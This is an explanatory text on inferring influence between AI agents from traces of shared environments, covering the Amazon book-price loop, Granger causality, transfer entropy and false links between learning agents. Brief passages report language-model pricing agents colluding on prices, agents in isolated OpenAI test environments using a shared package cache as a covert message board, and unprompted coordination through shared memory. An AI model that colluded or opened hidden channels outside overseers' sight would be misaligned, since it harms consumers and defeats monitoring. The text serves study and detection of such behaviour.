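# Inferring influence between AI agents from observational traces of shared environments

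## What traces of a shared environment contain

AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions for a person or company, often affect one another without exchanging a message. One agent changes a price, a post or a database entry, and another reads the change and acts on it. A *shared environment* is anything that several agents can read and change, such as a market, a forum or a database. Most shared environments produce a *trace*, a time-stamped record of what changed. They rarely produce a *call record*, a log entry showing that one system invoked, messaged or read from another. Agent A influences agent B if changing what A does would change what B does. Without call records, an investigator has to infer this influence from the trace.

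### Two sellers and a price list

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes an early case with unusually clean data. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of an out-of-print biology book for more than a million dollars. Once a day, profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, the two changes raised both prices by about 27% each round. At that rate, ten rounds take bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million on the first day to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

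Nothing suggests that the two pricing programs ever exchanged a message. Each needed only the public price page, and so did Eisen, who worked out both rules by reloading it. With profnath as A and bordeebook as B, one pass through the loop looks like this:

| Step | What happened | In the trace? | In a call record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes | profnath's program submits a new price | Yes, as a changed price | Yes, as a request to Amazon |
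| The environment changes | The page shows the new price | Yes | No |
| B reads | bordeebook's program fetches that price | No | Yes |
| B acts | bordeebook's program submits 1.270589 times as much | Yes, as a changed price | Yes, as a request to Amazon |

B's action is also a write, which A reads the next day, and the loop repeats. The trace does not include the read, which is the only step that connects the two sellers. Neither record contains the calculation B used to choose its action based on what it read.

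Companies log what their own agents do, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out a standard form for the entries. These logs are made up of *spans*, which are timed entries for single operations. Spans do not fully capture memory items or changes to outside state, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). The word "trace" can cause confusion, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the shared medium the "substrate" and uses "trace" for an agent's own log of inputs, reasoning and tool calls. Such a log would supply the missing record of what the agent read, but each operator normally holds only the logs of its own agents.

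The owner of the environment could log reads too, but often doesn't. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, data access logs are off by default for every service except one because they can be very large. Publicly accessible resources, like a public price list, generate no audit logs on Google Cloud.

Access rules can narrow down which agents might have influenced which others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a "directed resource meeting" from one agent to another as a case where the first has permission to write to a resource that the second has permission to read. Ruling out pairs without such a meeting may exclude most pairs of agents inside a company, but almost none on a public market.

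Eisen's inference was also easier because a multiplier that repeats to six decimal places is strong evidence of a fixed formula. Current pricing agents need not follow one. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models reach prices above the competitive level on their own. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found the same for agents that read raw market histories that included rivals' prices, but not for agents that received only summaries of their own profits. Agents that react to rivals' prices form the same feedback loop Eisen observed, but the rule each agent follows is much harder to infer from the prices alone.

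### Prices, content streams and state histories

Whether a price trace identifies the seller who set each price depends on where it is collected. Chen, Mislove and Wilson gathered prices in 2014 and 2015 for *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They used Amazon's shopping pages, which listed every seller by name, because its programming interface returned prices without the third-party sellers' identities. They visited each page every 25 minutes, so several changes between visits look like one. More frequent visits would have helped only to a limited extent, because Amazon stated that a new price could take up to 15 minutes to reach all its systems. When Chen and colleagues checked some pages every minute, old prices briefly reappeared after a change. Sellers could also subscribe to near-real-time updates on the 20 lowest prices for a product. Amazon presumably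 knew who subscribed, but the pages did not show which sellers had read which prices.

Germany has a better price trace. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, petrol station operators have had to report price changes for the main fuels "in real time" since August 2013, and the unit passes them on to consumer price services. Each price is linked to a known station. The Bundeskartellamt counted four to five price changes a day in 2014 and an average of 18 a day in early 2024, so a daily series would miss nearly all of them. The register doesn't record reads either, so a station manager who looks up a rival's price on one of those services adds nothing to it.

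A content stream is a sequence of posts, comments or messages on a platform that many agents can read. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a forum where AI agents write the posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from the forum's first 78 days. Each row identifies its author, and a comment's row also identifies the post and any earlier comment it answers. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) describes Moltbook data of the same form, with votes only as totals. A reply is partial evidence of reading, since an agent that answers a comment has presumably received it. The data do not record what an agent read but did not answer.

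Time stamps on such a stream can be precise to fractions of a second, as in the Moltbook data set that *Autoreflection* (2026) uses. But the record can still be incomplete. Gautam and colleagues ran a collector that fetched 50 posts every two minutes, and they estimate that it caught fewer than a tenth of the 371,085 posts agents wrote on February 9. Comments are even less complete. Of the posts that reported having comments, only 23.8% have any in the archive. If A's post is missing, B's reaction to it will look spontaneous.

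State histories record what a database contained at each moment. Microsoft's *Temporal tables* describes a system that keeps the old version of a row whenever the row changes, along with the start and end of the period in which that version was valid. The system adds no column for who made the change, although a designer could add one, and it does not record reads. The time stamps have seven decimal places, but they give the time at which a *transaction* (a group of changes that the database applies as a unit) began. All rows inserted in one transaction therefore share the same time. If a slow transaction starts before a quick one but finishes after it, the slow one still gets the earlier stamp, so the order of the stamps may not match the order in which other agents could see the changes.

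An experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) shows how much a state history can leave out. Four language-model agents shared a store of named values, but their prompts did not mention that others used it. The entries did not record who wrote them. In one run, two of the agents each held half of a calculation. Each wrote its half to the store, found the other's half there, and submitted the correct product, 1326. A history of the store would show only four writes within six seconds. The reads that made the correct answer possible appear only in the laboratory's step log.

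The same log also contains a read that did not change the final answer. One of the other two agents saved the result 52 under the name "eighth_term", and the fourth agent overwrote it with 77. The agent that had saved 52 read 77, judged it incorrect and still submitted 52. Even a perfect log of reads would therefore show only that two agents had contact, not that one influenced the other. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) makes a related point about agents that post to one another. A trader can have copied a phrase through the channel only if the platform had already shown it a peer's use of that phrase, but a model may also arrive at the same phrase alone.

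Agents can communicate through a shared store that nobody intended for communication. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. Investigators later counted about 1,200 agents on it.

### Three questions about influence

Suppose the trace is complete and exact. "Did A influence B?" can still mean any of three things:

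1. **Prediction.** Does A's past help predict what B does next? This concerns P(b | a), the probability of B's action given that one has observed A's. Granger causality and transfer entropy are tests of this kind, and they also take B's own past into account.
2. **Intervention.** Would changing A change B? This concerns P(b | do(a)), where do(a) means that someone sets A's action from outside.
3. **A particular event.** Did A's action cause this price cut, or this post? The answer turns on what B would have done on that occasion had A acted differently, given what both in fact did. Philosophers and computer scientists discuss it under the name *actual causation*.

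The order follows Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) lists "Was it X that caused Y?" among the questions on the top level, counterfactuals. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

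One agent's actions can predict another's without influencing them. Suppose B always charges 1% less than A charged an hour earlier. In a second market, A and B both follow a wholesale price, A immediately and B an hour later, with B again 1% lower. The two markets leave identical traces, and in both, A's price perfectly predicts B's. But if someone forced A's price up by a euro, B would follow in the first market and not react in the second. Analyzing the prices alone cannot distinguish the two markets. That requires an experiment or outside knowledge of what B reads.

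Experiments run out too. Let A either cut its price or hold it, and let B cut on half of all days whatever A does. Perhaps B tosses a coin and ignores A. Or perhaps B tosses a coin to decide whether to copy A's move or do the opposite. An experimenter who sets A's price and counts B's cuts gets 50% under both rules, with A cutting and with A holding:

P(B cuts | do(A cuts)) = P(B cuts | do(A holds)) = 1/2

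If agents A and B both cut on the same day, B may have been ignoring A and would have cut anyway, or B may have been copying A and would have held if A had held. In the second case, A's cut caused B's. Distinguishing the two cases requires a *structural model*, a set of equations for how each action comes about, including whatever determined B's rule that day.

### Causal diagrams

Small diagrams help to keep these cases apart. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X to a different value, with everything else in the diagram held fixed, could change Y. Two patterns matter most:

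```
Common cause:    A <-- N --> B
Mediator:        A --> P --> B
```

A *common cause*, or confounder, affects both agents and makes their actions correlate even if neither reacts to the other. For example, since April 1, 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon (tuenews, *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day*, 2026). Two stations that raise their prices at 12:00 are both following the rule and may not be reacting to each other.

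A *mediator* is a variable through which influence passes. On Amazon, the mediator was the price page. If bordeebook's program read a frozen copy of that page, profnath's changes would no longer reach it. An analyst can remove a false link created by the common cause N by comparing cases in which N had the same value, but should not do this with the mediator P, because that would remove the real influence.

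An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets A's action from outside. In the diagram it deletes every arrow that points into A, because N no longer has any say in what A does, and leaves the other arrows alone:

```
Before:               N --> A --> P --> B,   N --> B
After do(A = a):            A --> P --> B,   N --> B
```

*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) explains that setting A = a affects only A's descendants, the variables reachable by following arrows from A. Observing a high price at A, however, also gives information about N, and therefore about B, even where no path leads from A to B.

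The Amazon loop ended with something close to an accidental intervention. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed the price at its peak. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, which the daily rule could not have produced. Soon afterwards bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. A common cause, such as jokes about the book spreading online, would be unlikely to produce that ratio, though it might have led both sellers to cut their prices at once.

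Cases are seldom this clean, partly because the same environment can be a mediator and a common cause at once. Suppose wholesale costs rise overnight and several other sellers put their prices up. A and B both see this on the public list in the morning, and both raise their own prices. A happens to move first, A's new price appears on the list, and B reacts to that as well:

```
morning list --> A --> later list --> B
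morning list -----------------------> B
```

The morning list is a common cause of the two increases, since it gave A and B the same news. The later list, which shows A's new price, is a mediator between A's increase and B's. Both lists are versions of the same public page, distinguished only by time. An analyst who has both versions can control for the morning list but not the later one. If a crawler visits the page every 25 minutes and both agents raise their prices between two visits, the later list is missing from the record, and B's reaction to A looks the same as a reaction to the morning's news.

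## Prediction tests: Granger causality and transfer entropy

An analyst can use the trace alone to test whether A's past helps to predict B, without running an experiment or knowing how either agent works. The best-known test comes from Granger (1969). *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* first defines Y as causing X if forecasts of X based on all the information in the universe would be less accurate without Y's past. Granger called the appeal to all information "completely unreal" and replaced it with a chosen set of recorded series, and the perfect forecast with the best linear one. "A Granger-causes B" is therefore always a claim about forecasts from a particular set of records.

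### Granger's test on two sellers

Suppose sellers A and B each publish a price every hour. Let A(t) and B(t) be the amounts, in euros, by which their prices in hour t differ from their usual level. A's deviations are independent draws with variance 1.25, and B follows this rule:

```
B(t) = 0.8 A(t−1) + noise,    noise variance 0.45
```

The noise stands for everything else that moves B's price. A influences B here because if someone raised A's price by a euro, B's price would be 80 cents higher an hour later. An analyst with only the two price columns would test for this influence as follows.

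1. **Fit B on its own past.** The regression is B(t) = constant + b·B(t−1) + error. A's draws are independent from hour to hour, so B's prices are too, and B's own past is no help. The error variance is B's whole variance, 0.8² × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25.
2. **Refit with A's past added.** The regression is now B(t) = constant + b·B(t−1) + a·A(t−1) + error. With enough data, a comes out near 0.8, b near zero and the error variance near 0.45.
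3. **Compare the two error variances.** The usual statistic is the natural logarithm of their ratio, F = ln(1.25/0.45) = 1.02. It would be zero if A's past made no difference.
4. **Test the difference.** Even a useless series lowers the error variance a little, because the extra coefficient fits some of the noise. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, note that in large samples the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution when there is no real link. In practice the analyst multiplies F by the number of hours. With 100 hours that gives 102, and the 5% cutoff for one added coefficient is 3.84.

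With those 100 hours, an F above about 0.04 would be significant, which corresponds to a drop of roughly 4% in the error variance. If the sellers are swapped, F is zero, because nothing predicts A's independent draws. When the test is positive in both directions, Granger calls it feedback.

Each regression uses one set of coefficients for the whole period, so the test assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of the series does not change over time.

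The test also needs A to behave in ways that B's history does not predict, so it would have failed on Eisen's two Amazon booksellers. While their loop ran, bordeebook's price grew by the same factor every day. Its own past predicted the next price perfectly, so profnath's past prices could not improve the prediction. Granger accepted that, under his definition, nothing else can count as the cause of a series that is exactly predictable from its own past. The pattern broke only once, when the price crashed, and one event is too small a sample for the test. It would therefore have produced no result in a case with unusually strong evidence of influence. Influence is easier to test between agents whose prices vary irregularly, although their behavior is harder to understand.

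### Adding a third series

The conditional version of the test puts the past of a third series, Z, into both regressions:

```
F(A→B | Z) = ln( error variance using B and Z / error variance using B, Z and A )
```

Suppose Z is last hour's delivery cost, which B passes on to customers and A ignores. B's noise variance is 0.45, of which Z accounts for 0.25. Including Z in both regressions lowers the error variances to 1.00 and 0.20, and F rises from 1.02 to ln 5 = 1.61. B still responds to A by 80 cents per euro. F rose only because Z explains part of B's noise, so F does not measure the size of an effect.

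Conditioning can also take the statistic to zero. Suppose B never looks at A's page but reads a comparison site, C, which shows A's price an hour late:

```
C(t) = A(t−1)
B(t) = 0.8 C(t−1) + noise
```

A's price from two hours ago predicts B as well as before, and an analyst who includes it gets F = 1.02 again. When both regressions include C's past, A's past adds nothing and F is zero. A still influences B through the site, which is a mediator.

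Whether that zero is right depends on the question. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) aims to recover only the direct links in a network. It shows that pairwise tests without the right conditioning produce many false links on tree-shaped networks. But the same conditioning would mislead an investigator who wants to know whether A affected B by any route.

The third series is most useful when it drives both agents. Granger warned that leaving out such a series can produce "spurious causality". Including a rough substitute for it may not be enough, and here his own example goes wrong. Let M be an unrecorded series that drives X an hour later, and let Y and Z be two noisy readings of M:

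```
X(t) = M(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = M(t) + noise
Z(t) = M(t) + noise
```

Y and Z each predict X, though neither affects it. By Granger's definition, both cause X even when all three series are in the set, because two noisy readings of M predict X better than one. Granger wrote that neither does in that case. If M and the noises are all independent with variance 1, the prediction error for X has variance 1.50 with one reading and 1.33 with both. The false links disappear only when M itself is recorded.

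Correlation between the agents produces the opposite error. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compare two quantities in a linear model. One is the response, R: how far B's next value moves when A fluctuates by a typical amount, squared and divided by the noise variance. The other is the relative increase in prediction error when the analyst drops A's past. They are related by

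```
increase in error = R (1 − ρ²)
```

where ρ is the correlation between A and B in the same hour. In the two-seller example ρ is zero and R is 0.64 × 1.25/0.45 = 1.78, and ln(1 + 1.78) gives back the familiar 1.02. If the two prices had a correlation of 0.9 and the same R, only 19% of the response would register, and F would fall to 0.29. B's own last price would already contain most of what A's last price has to offer.

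More conditioning series can only widen this gap. In brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found the Granger measure 39% below the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73% below when they added all the other regions. These comparisons hold the noise fixed, whereas conditioning reduced the noise in the delivery-cost example, which is why F went up there. Prices in one market tend to move together, so a low conditional statistic for them is weak evidence against influence.

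### Transfer entropy

Linear regression misses some simple rules. Suppose B cuts its price whenever A has moved far from its usual level, whether up or down. A straight line fitted to the data would be flat, so F would be close to zero. Transfer entropy can detect such rules because it compares whole probability distributions.

It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome known in advance has none. The transfer entropy from A to B is the uncertainty about B's next step that A's past removes once B's own past is known:

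```
T(A→B) = H( B(t) | past of B ) − H( B(t) | past of B, past of A )
       = I( B(t) ; past of A | past of B )
```

The second line is the same quantity under its standard name, conditional mutual information.

Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) because an older measure, the mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of the other, could not separate information exchange from shared history. He compared the two measures on a simulated chain of units in which each unit affected only the next. At one setting, the units settled into a cycle that repeated every two steps. The delayed mutual information was then one bit, because either unit's state could be inferred from the other's, but the transfer entropy was zero. Two shops that both raise prices at noon and lower them at midnight would give the same results. Across all settings,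 transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero.

For Gaussian (normally distributed) variables, transfer entropy is exactly half the Granger statistic. The proof by Barnett and colleagues rests on the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. When one entropy is subtracted from the other, the constants cancel:

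```
T = ½ ln(1.25) − ½ ln(0.45) = ½ × 1.02 = 0.51 nats = 0.74 bits
```

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The equality fails for non-Gaussian distributions, though Barnett and colleagues note that a nonzero Granger statistic still implies a nonzero transfer entropy. They add that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive series must be linear, so transfer entropy detects nothing in such data that Granger causality would miss.

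Exact rules cause trouble for transfer entropy too. In the two-seller example, T grows without limit as the noise shrinks toward zero. More generally, *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves that transfer entropy is infinite if B's next value is an exact function of the two pasts and B's own past leaves a continuous range of values open. Transfer entropy can then be used to detect influence but not to rank one influence above another. Real prices come in cents, which keeps the figure finite but makes it depend on how fine the price grid is. For a program that copies a rival exactly, recording prices in cents instead of ten-cent steps adds about 3.3 bits, even though neither agent behaves differently. Bian and Bollt recommend comparing systems on the same grid.

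Directed information is a close relative. It adds up the information over a whole history instead of giving a figure per step, and it takes in everything A has done up to and including the present:

```
directed information = sum over t of I( B(t) ; A(1), …, A(t) | B(1), …, B(t−1) )
```

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses it as the basic measure for language models, which generate text one token at a time, each depending on everything before it.

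### Estimating it from a trace

The simplest estimate comes from counting. Suppose a trace records, for 400 days, only whether each seller cut its price or held it:

| B yesterday | A yesterday | Days | B cuts today | B holds today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Cut | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Cut | Held | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Held | Cut | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Held | Held | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Whether or not B cut yesterday, it cuts today on 100 of the 200 days, so knowing only B's previous move leaves one bit of uncertainty. If A's move is also known, the chances are 80 to 20 and the uncertainty falls to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. The estimated transfer entropy is the difference, 0.28 bits.

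Estimates of this kind run too high in small samples. They can't be negative, and even if B ignored A, chance would make the rows differ a little. For large samples the expected excess, in nats, is

```
(B's outcomes − 1) × (A's histories − 1) × (B's histories) / (2 × observations)
```

That is 2/800 here, or about 0.004 bits, which is negligible. It would be much larger with five price levels and two past days for each seller, because there would then be 625 possible joint histories. Over 400 days, even if all histories were equally likely, about half the days would have a history that occurs on no other day. A history that occurs once appears to predict the next step perfectly, so the estimate would be large even for sellers who ignore each other.

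Measuring continuous prices more finely leads to the same shortage of data. As an alternative to fixed boxes, Schreiber looked up past moments that resembled the present one within some radius. When he applied this to a sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates, the estimates fell towards zero at small radii because too few moments were close enough to compare. *AGM-TE* (Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou, 2025) avoids counting by training two forecasting models, one with access to A's past and one without, and taking the difference in how well they predict B. On more than 100 benchmark tasks, this was more accurate than existing estimators and needed less data.

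The number of past steps, or lags, matters as much as the estimator. Suppose A has no influence at all and merely repeats B's previous price, while B has a two-hour rhythm:

```
A(t) = B(t−1)
B(t) = 0.8 B(t−2) + noise
```

An analyst who includes only one lag of B will find that A's last price is an excellent predictor, removing 64% of the variance, because it is a copy of B's price from two hours ago. F is 1.02 and, with Gaussian noise, T is 0.51 nats, the same values as for the seller who really does lead. Adding a second lag of B reduces both to zero. For this reason, *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) recommends, in general, letting the number of B's lags go to infinity, which no finite trace allows. Too few lags of A make the test miss real influence. For example, if B takes three hours to react to A, A's last price alone does not help predict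 B's reaction. Analysts usually choose the number of lags with a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes each extra coefficient.

To decide whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, an analyst can run a *surrogate test*:

1. Compute T on the real trace.
2. Shuffle A's series in time and leave B's alone, so that each of B's steps keeps its own past but gets A's move from a random day.
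3. Compute T again on the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times, count how many results are at least as large as the real one, add one to the count and divide by 1,000.

In the 400-day example, about one shuffle in twenty would give more than 0.011 bits. Probably none would come near 0.28, so the p-value would be 0.001. The average over the shuffles also estimates the small-sample excess, which the analyst can subtract.

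Surrogates were attractive partly because, as far as Barnett and colleagues knew, there was no general formula for how transfer entropy estimates vary by chance. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) shows that the measure belongs to a class of statistics whose large-sample behaviour is well understood. Shuffling remains useful when the sample is too small for these large-sample results to apply.

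Free shuffling also destroys any pattern within A's own series. If A keeps a price for days at a time, the shuffled version changes price much more often than A does, and the comparison may be unfair. A common remedy is to shift the whole series by a random amount and wrap the end round to the beginning. Both methods treat all stretches of the trace as interchangeable. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this fails when the agents are learning and their behaviour drifts.

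A significant result rules out only chance, so the sellers in the earlier wholesale-price example would easily pass the test. False positives also multiply when there are many agents. A hundred agents form 9,900 ordered pairs, so a 5% cutoff would flag about 495 of them even if no agent affected any other. The analyst therefore needs a much stricter cutoff, which requires many more shuffles.

Posts and orders arrive at irregular times, so hourly or daily steps fit them badly. Wide intervals put A's post and B's reply in the same step, and narrow ones are nearly all empty. The event-time version of the test models B's rate of posting, λ, which changes from moment to moment. In one model the rate depends on B's own earlier posts. In the other it depends on A's as well. The analyst compares their log-likelihoods:

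```
log-likelihood = sum of ln λ(t) over B's posts − integral of λ(t) over the whole period
```

A model scores well on this measure if its rate is high when B posts and low otherwise. Neuroscientists use the same method to study when nerve cells fire. The method uses the recorded time stamps without correction, so late or missing posts affect the result directly.

### The exclusive-or examples

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy, despite its name, should not be read as information flowing from A to B. By information flow they mean information now in B whose cause lies solely in A's past. They give two small systems in which transfer entropy and this flow differ. Both systems use exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

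Recast as sellers, the two-agent system works like this. Each day A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cut (1) or hold (0). B's price is either low (1) or high (0), and B switches whenever A cut the day before:

| A yesterday | B yesterday | B today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither A's past nor B's past alone helps predict B's price, which is equally likely to be low or high. Together they determine it exactly, so T(A→B) is one bit, the maximum possible. But an analyst who started with A's past and then added B's would attribute the whole bit to B's past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two series jointly, and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to A.

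In the three-agent system, A and B each toss a fair coin to decide whether to cut, and a third seller, C, cuts if exactly one of them cut the day before. A and B together determine every move C makes, but T(A→C) and T(B→C) are both zero. Any two of the three series are statistically independent, so no pairwise test would detect the influence. Conditional transfer entropy does detect it, because the past of either A or B supplies one bit about C once the other's past is given.

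Conditioning on B's past removes the information that A and B both supply, but it also adds information that they supply only in combination. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of the information that only A supplies and the information that requires A and B together. Researchers have no generally accepted way to measure the two separately. James and colleagues extend the objection to conditional transfer entropy and to directed information, which they describe as essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

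If an investigator asks whether A influences B, the two-agent result is correct, because B would have switched if A had cut instead of holding. The figure of one bit is misleading only if it is read as A's share of the credit. The three-agent result is worse, since a scan of all pairs would miss a real influence. It has the same structure as the earlier coin-toss example, with B's move in place of the coin, but the trace records B's move, so an analyst can find the link by conditioning on it.

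The exact zeros also depend on A and B each being equally likely to cut or not. If B cut on 80% of days instead of half, T(A→C) would rise from zero to 0.28 bits, while T(B→C) would still be zero because A's coin remains fair. Real agents are seldom so evenly balanced, so a pairwise scan is more likely to understate a joint influence than to miss it entirely. Searching for joint influences is possible in principle, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of sources considered together. One target among 100 agents has 99 possible single sources, 4,851 pairs and 156,849 triples.

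Defenders of transfer entropy can accept both examples, because it is still a sound measure of how much one series helps to predict another. James and colleagues say they do not object to that use. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, written three years before their critique, already restricted the phrase "information transfer" to sources known to be among the target's causes, and called the version without a third series "apparent" transfer entropy.

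This reply settles the dispute over the name, but it is little help to an investigator who has only a trace and no call records. It requires the analyst to know the causes before measuring the transfer, whereas the investigator hopes to infer the causes from the measured transfer. Ay and Polani proposed a measure of information flow that uses intervention instead of observation, but James and colleagues suspect that it also confuses joint influence with individual influence.

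### Transfer entropy between texts

Posts and comments are harder to handle than prices because the same sentence almost never occurs twice, so there is nothing to count. Early work turned text into numbers first. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tracked the topics of Twitter users' posts, and Kiddle and colleagues tracked how toxic each user's posts were. Both then applied transfer entropy to the resulting series. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, skip this step. They get the probabilities from a language model, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. *Semantic transfer entropy* is the average of

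```
log p( B's next post | all earlier posts )
  − log p( B's next post | all earlier posts except A's recent ones )
```

divided by the number of tokens in B's post. If A's posts make B's wording easier to predict, the difference is positive.

To calculate the second probability, Goodall and colleagues leave A's posts in place, because deleting them would shift the position of everything after them and alter how the model represents every later message. They change the model's attention, the mechanism through which each token's prediction draws on earlier tokens, by blocking only the connections from B's next post to A's recent posts. Some of A's content can still get through, because other messages in the thread have already drawn on it, and this would tend to make the measure too low.

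They used a version of the surrogate test to choose how far back to look. For the persuasion data described below, they tried windows of 1 to 25 turns and, for each conversation, subtracted the median result of three shuffled copies from the original result. They then chose 16 turns, the shortest window that reached 95% of the peak. Three shuffles are enough to pick a window but far too few to calculate a p-value for a single conversation. For the generated dialogues and the counselling sessions, they used a window of five turns.

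The main results, with a small open model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, supplying the probabilities, were these:

| Conversations | Comparison | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 generated dialogues between "rigid" and "flexible" speakers | Flexible to rigid, against rigid to flexible | 0.51 against 0.45 |
| 300 appeals for a charity donation | Persuader to listener, against the reverse | 1.70 against 0.05 |
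| 133 counselling sessions | Therapist to client, in low-quality against high-quality sessions | 1.62 against 0.76 |

Goodall and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models and found all three differences in the same direction, although the counselling result fell just short of significance with one model (p = 0.055).

The charity data are the most informative about what the measure captures. In 98% of conversations, the persuader's text helped predict the listener's more than the reverse. But the size of the effect had no detectable relation to whether the listener gave money (p = 0.84), and personal stories, a standard persuasion technique, were associated with lower values. This is probably because a direct question makes the answer easy to predict, whether or not it changes anyone's mind, while a story allows a wider range of replies. The counselling result fits this explanation.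 Those sessions used motivational interviewing, in which therapists are supposed to follow the client's lead, and the therapist's words best predicted the client's in the poor sessions. So the measure reflects who directs a conversation, which is a kind of influence, but it doesn't measure persuasion.

The generated dialogues are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each dialogue in a single response, so none of them was an interaction between separately run agents.

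Goodall and colleagues also tried to separate joint from individual contributions, the problem raised by the exclusive-or examples. On small networks trained to compute exclusive-or, their method correctly attributed most of the bit to the two inputs in combination. Across 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises, the joint part averaged 0.32 bits per token, but it rose to 0.51 when the researchers swapped in premises from unrelated essays. They attribute the rise to the formula, which assigns to the joint part whatever the individual parts do not explain. A positive joint figure is therefore poor evidence that two posts combined to shape a third.

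Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that any causal interpretation needs the same assumptions as Granger's test: stationarity, no hidden common cause and a model that predicts the text adequately. Stationarity is doubtful in conversations because topics change as people talk. The absence of a hidden common cause is also doubtful on a public forum, because two agents that discuss the same news story will use many of the same words. The figures also depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. For the charity appeals, Mistral-7B gave 2.61 bits per token and LLaMA gave 1.70, so comparisons are meaningful only within one model.

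None of these conversations was between AI agents operated by different parties. *CASPIAN* (2026) applies a conditional transfer entropy to language-model agents, but it uses logs of their messages, memory and tool use, which an outside investigator lacks.

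## False links between learning agents whose behaviour drifts

Granger causality and transfer entropy assume stationarity, which learning agents usually violate. An agent that learns by trial and error tends to try many actions at random early on and act more consistently later, so the frequency of each action changes over the trace. Two such agents can appear linked even if they have never shared an environment.

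Suppose sellers A and B ignore each other. In the first half of the trace both are still experimenting, and each cuts its price on 50% of days. In the second half each cuts on 10% of days. An analyst who pools all the days would find this:

| B yesterday | A yesterday | Chance that B cuts today |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Cut | 48% |
| Cut | Held | 39% |
| Held | Cut | 39% |
| Held | Held | 19% |

A's last move helps to predict B's next move even when B's own last move is known, because a cut by A suggests that the day falls in the first half, when B also cuts often. The transfer entropy from A to B is about 0.02 bits.

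The ordinary surrogate test then shuffles A's days across the whole trace, which spreads A's cuts evenly over both halves. In the shuffled copies, A's move no longer carries information about the date, so the transfer entropy is close to zero. The real value is larger than almost all the shuffled values, so the test is positive. A longer trace doesn't help, because the shuffled values shrink further while the real one stays at 0.02.

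### An experiment with agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis, in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used simulated agents so that they would know the right answer. Most of their results concern Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. A Q-learner sometimes picks at random instead, with a probability called the exploration rate. This rate began at 100%, shrank by 0.05% of its current value each round and reached its floor of 2% at round 7,823 of 12,000.

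The agents played two games. In the public goods game, a social dilemma, each agent decides every round whether to cooperate and sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round. In the congestion game, agents advance along a corridor and their payoff depends on how many arrive together.

For each of 100 random seeds (starting values for the random-number generator), Papadopoulos and Psannis ran each game six times. They took one learner from each run and formed 20 ordered pairs of learners from different runs, which makes 2,000 pairs per game. The two agents in a pair had never met, so any link between them is false. With a 5% cutoff, a sound test should flag about 100 of the 2,000. The actual rates were:

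| Method | Public goods game | Congestion game |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, ordinary shuffling | 100% | 99.95% |
| Whole trace, circular shift | 100% | 98.2% |
| Rounds 8,000 to 12,000 only, ordinary shuffling | 3.05% | 11.8% |
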